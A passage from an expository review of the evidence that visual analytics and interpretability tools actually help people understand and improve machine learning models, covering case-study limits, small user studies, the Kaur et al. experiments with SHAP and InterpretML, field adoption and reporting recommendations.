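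A third objection concerns claims about causes. A user who sees inactive units in a display may conclude that these units cause the model's poor accuracy. The user can test this on that model by removing the units, but a claim about all models of that type requires tests on other models. Displays can also suggest causes that don't exist. Sixteen of the papers used t-SNE or a similar projection, which can show clusters that are absent from the data. LSTMVis avoided projections because users found the results harder to interpret without a direct connection to the text.

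Hardly any papers report how long it took to find a good example. Suppose a tool reveals something useful in 10% of models. A team that tries it on 20 models has an 88% chance of at least one success. That is enough for a case study, but readers who see only the success can't tell whether the tool works every time or only occasionally.

### What a case study can prove

Subramonyam and Hullman also give the main defence of this research. Many of the papers resemble design studies, in which researchers examine a real problem that particular experts face, build a tool for it and draw lessons for later designs. Such work is exploratory, and it may be too early to expect results that others can replicate. A single real success in a case study can also show that a tool has a use. For example, a What-If Tool user discovered that a variable never reached the production model, and confirming that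 bug did not require a comparison group.

This defence works only if the finding is correct. When an expert says that a cluster looks meaningful, the case study shows only that the expert found it plausible. A couple of the 52 papers tested their findings on other data or with another method, but most relied on the expert's judgement. Even a confirmed finding doesn't show how often the tool succeeds or whether the expert would have found the fault without it. The designers of the tumour network, for example, had arrived at the same repair as the DeepEyes team by trial and error.

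The dispute is therefore mostly about what authors conclude from their case studies. Some papers cite earlier case studies as proof that visual analytics "has achieved great success" in interpreting neural networks. Showing that a tool can help in at least one case doesn't support such a general claim, but it can justify a more rigorous test.

Those tests are hard to run because experts are scarce. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 evaluations from 67 papers and found a median of six participants. These were the more thorough papers, since the survey excluded those with only the authors' own usage scenarios. Suppose three of six people can find a fault with or without the tool. If the six are randomly split into two equal groups, all three will be in the tool group one time in 20, and a useless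 tool will appear to work perfectly. A study would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% in the share of people who find a fault.

A fair comparison can also be hard to define. ATMSeer's developers found no existing system that was reasonable to compare with their tool, which steers automated model searches, so they observed 13 users instead. That justifies not comparing it with another specialised tool, but researchers can usually still compare a tool with the code and charts that people already use. Sperrle and colleagues suggest testing parts of an expert tool on non-experts, who are easier to recruit, but warn against assuming that the results apply to experts.

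### The claim of "unequivocal evidence"

Xing and colleagues are far more confident. They write that their 2026 survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, based on the published systems they surveyed and the actions people took with them.

Most of the papers report an action, but the survey did not record whether the models improved. This omission matters because, in the 2023 figures, 27 papers reported an actual action but only 19 reported any effect.

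The sample also misses most failures, because researchers rarely publish a tool that didn't help its users. Xing and colleagues excluded empirical studies that did not involve a concrete visual analytics system, which may have removed some of the research most likely to reveal problems. The survey also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people tuned hyperparameters, the most common reported action, better with the visual tools than with a script or an automatic search.

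Xing and colleagues support their conclusion with an argument from information theory. Developing a model means searching an enormous space of possible programs, and a person's knowledge can narrow the search. Raw data take too long to read, and a few summary statistics discard too much information. A chart preserves more of it and, they argue, takes about as much effort to read as the statistics. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure how much information users gained or how much effort they spent. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that narrowing the search can exclude the best models.

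The survey is good evidence that researchers have built many ways for people to change a model, and it shows which ones are common. Its method can't determine whether these tools work better than the alternatives. Xing and colleagues do not cite the paper in which Subramonyam and Hullman raised this problem three years earlier.

### Data scientists and planted faults

The argument from information theory depends on people reading charts correctly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Interpreting Interpretability*, using two popular tools. InterpretML can train a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input variable, and draw those curves. The SHAP package uses Shapley values to show how much each variable contributed to a model's output. Both tools rank the variables by importance, plot the effect of single variables and explain individual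 predictions.

Kaur and colleagues asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task based on 1994 US census records, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the whole dataset. This produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions.

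Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model in a programming notebook, each with one of the two tools and a printed tutorial. The researchers asked about every problem area and gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests.

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages of some high earners replaced with 38 | 4 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
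| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data possibly too old for current predictions | 10 |
| Too few errors shown to plan an improvement | 8 |

The first four problems were faults planted in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence on income, did not know why, and decided it made sense.

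Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists online, showing them static images instead of the notebook. About half saw normal charts. For the others, the researchers had rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared most important. If the participants' trust were well placed, the altered charts should have made them more cautious.

Participants who saw the altered charts had less confidence in the model, but there was no significant difference in how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Many relied on intuition or made up a story to fit the chart. One person who saw altered charts wrote that they made "actual sense" because a college education, full-time work and marriage went with a high income.

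Few participants could explain what the charts measured. In the explanations of individual predictions, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half showed no understanding of the axis. People who used the GAM charts read them more accurately than people who used SHAP and found the task less demanding.

People who had worked with machine learning for longer also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This finding comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis, but it fits later interviews and observations. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied 23 novice and expert data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices' use of such tools, while efficiency and caution drove the experts'.

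Kaur's studies show that people can have the relevant chart in front of them, feel confident and still miss the fault. They don't show that the charts did harm, because nobody in them worked without a tool. People with only the raw data might have noticed even fewer faults.

Kaur and colleagues recommend interactive tools that let users ask follow-up questions, and Sperrle and colleagues describe a 2019 lab study by Hohman and others in which interaction was essential to people's understanding of a model. But participants in that study were eager to rationalise explanations before questioning whether they were correct. Interaction makes it easier to test an explanation, but users must first suspect that it could be wrong.

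Training might help with that. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten practitioners answered questions successfully with a new tool, but they struggled with background concepts such as the probability of a class before the model sees any evidence. The paper argues that every such tool should come with a well-designed tutorial. But Kaur's participants had tutorials too, so designers should also check that users have understood the tutorials.

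### Comparisons with and without a tool

Several experiments have compared a tool with a simpler alternative, and the most consistent gains are in reading and finding information. Practitioners judged classifiers faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix, and people answered questions about an agent's run faster with AgentGUI than with a standard dashboard. The results for diagnosis are less certain. In Hutter and Pradel's small study, people using AgentStepper found more bugs than people reading logs, but both groups understood the run about equally well.

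A simpler display can also help people more than a new one. In the first experiment on feature visualization, people predicted a unit's response better from ordinary photographs than from synthetic images. The synthetic images still raised accuracy well above chance, so a study without the photographs would have found that they helped. Whether a new display looks useful can therefore depend on what it is compared with.

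Some studies measure the resulting model to test the field's main promise, that visualization leads to better models. A questionnaire about the display can't test this. Sperrle and colleagues describe an experiment with FeatureInsight, a tool that helps people think of input variables for text classifiers. Participants worked under four conditions, and the researchers trained classifiers with the variables from each condition. The classifiers' precision and recall differed significantly between some of the conditions.

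Some results, such as a division of documents into topics, have no correct answer to compare with. In three studies of topic models, El-Assady and colleagues had independent raters judge the models before and after users refined them, without telling the raters which was which. This prevents raters from favouring the refined version just because they know it was refined. The comparison doesn't show whether users would have refined the models equally well with another tool.

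Even when a tool clearly shows which model performs better, people may not choose it. In the ATMSeer study, nine of the 13 participants said they would consider choosing a familiar model over an unfamiliar one that performed better.

Experiments on trust have produced mixed results. Dasgupta and colleagues compared a specialised biomedical tool with the software participants normally used, such as R or Excel. Trust was significantly higher with the specialised tool on two of four complex tasks and no different on simple ones. The difference appeared only among people with little experience. Readers can't tell whether the extra trust was justified without knowing whether these people's answers were also more accurate.

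Smith-Renner and colleagues ran a large online experiment with a poor model. Explanations lowered people's trust in the model, which is desirable because it deserved little trust. However, people trusted it more when they could give feedback. This is worrying because the model could not learn from the feedback, although some participants believed that it did. Many VIS4ML tools combine explanations with ways to correct the model, so their designers should make clear when a correction has changed the model.

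### Use outside the laboratory

Regular use is another possible sign that a tool helps, since developers tend to abandon tools that waste their time. Facebook added ActiVis to its internal machine learning platform, Uber built Manifold for models in production, and Google released TensorBoard and the What-If Tool to the public. But availability is weaker evidence than repeated use, because a company can offer a tool that few people use.

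There is more detailed evidence for HyperTendril, another tool for steering automatic model searches. According to Sperrle and colleagues, its developers installed it at an AI research company and collected usage data for four months. They then interviewed the three most active users about their work with the tool. The interviews indicated that human knowledge could lead to better models in less time. However, these three people were the most likely to have benefited. Interviews with people who had stopped using the tool would show more about its limits.

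Such long studies are uncommon. Only two of the 71 evaluations that Sperrle and colleagues reviewed used what they call long-term analytics. In one, five experts worked on predicting diabetes and met the researchers every two weeks for four months. The researchers also used the meetings to design the tool, so the study provides little evidence of whether people would keep using it without the researchers' support.

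The LSTMVis site had 5,600 visitors in its first week, but few tried the demonstration, so the figure is weak evidence of the tool's value. People made 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, which is stronger evidence because making a graph takes some effort. To judge lasting value, researchers would need to know how many people return after several months and what they change as a result of using the tools.

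Wide use doesn't prove that people use a tool well. SHAP and InterpretML were already popular when Kaur and colleagues studied them, and several participants trusted the tools for that reason. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Many people can therefore misread a popular chart in the same way.

The two packages also run in the notebooks where data scientists already write code, which has probably helped the packages spread, whereas many research tools require users to move their model and data into a separate program. Xing and colleagues suggest that practitioners may prefer to make some changes to a model in code, which would help explain why some users acted outside the tool. A tool that runs in a notebook could suit this preference.

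### Better reporting

Some of these gaps would be cheap to close. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that papers report:

1. all datasets in the examples and evaluations;
2. limits on the size of the data or model, including memory;
3. the time users need to learn the tool;
4. where users became confused or failed;
5. figures for the model and its use before and after a change;
6. the settings of methods such as t-SNE and how the authors chose them;
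7. how much time and effort the authors spent finding their examples.

The fifth item would show whether a finding had any effect, and the seventh would help readers judge how often to expect one. Subramonyam and Hullman call their proposals tentative because nobody has tested whether they improve research.

Sperrle and colleagues had already published a checklist for planning user studies and a form for reporting them. The form covers the research questions, the comparison conditions, the training and the participants' expertise. About 35% of the evaluations they reviewed gave no information about training. They also ask authors to publish their study materials, define terms such as "trustworthiness" and state which parts of a tool they did not evaluate. Their data show why the last request matters, since they list 12 papers that cite trustworthy models as a motivation and only eight that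 measured trustworthiness.

More recent papers follow these recommendations unevenly. The AttributionScanner paper gives accuracy before and after retraining and explains why earlier designs failed. The LCIP paper reports which editing task most participants could not complete. Hutter and Pradel used a comparison group, reported whom they excluded, and published their code and data. But the ConceptViz paper does not report how many students found a suitable feature, and the account of the street-number repair does not report how the test images were treated.

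Poor reporting of settings is a persistent weakness. Hardly any of the papers in Jeon and colleagues' review of projections gave their settings. Some of those papers are older than the recommendations, so the review doesn't show whether authors have ignored that advice.

A few examples can't establish a trend. Xing and colleagues covered papers up to 2025 and could have looked for one, but they recorded the actions that papers reported, not measured effects, learning times or failed attempts. Applying the 2023 categories to newer papers would show whether the share reporting what happened to the model has risen above 19 in 52.
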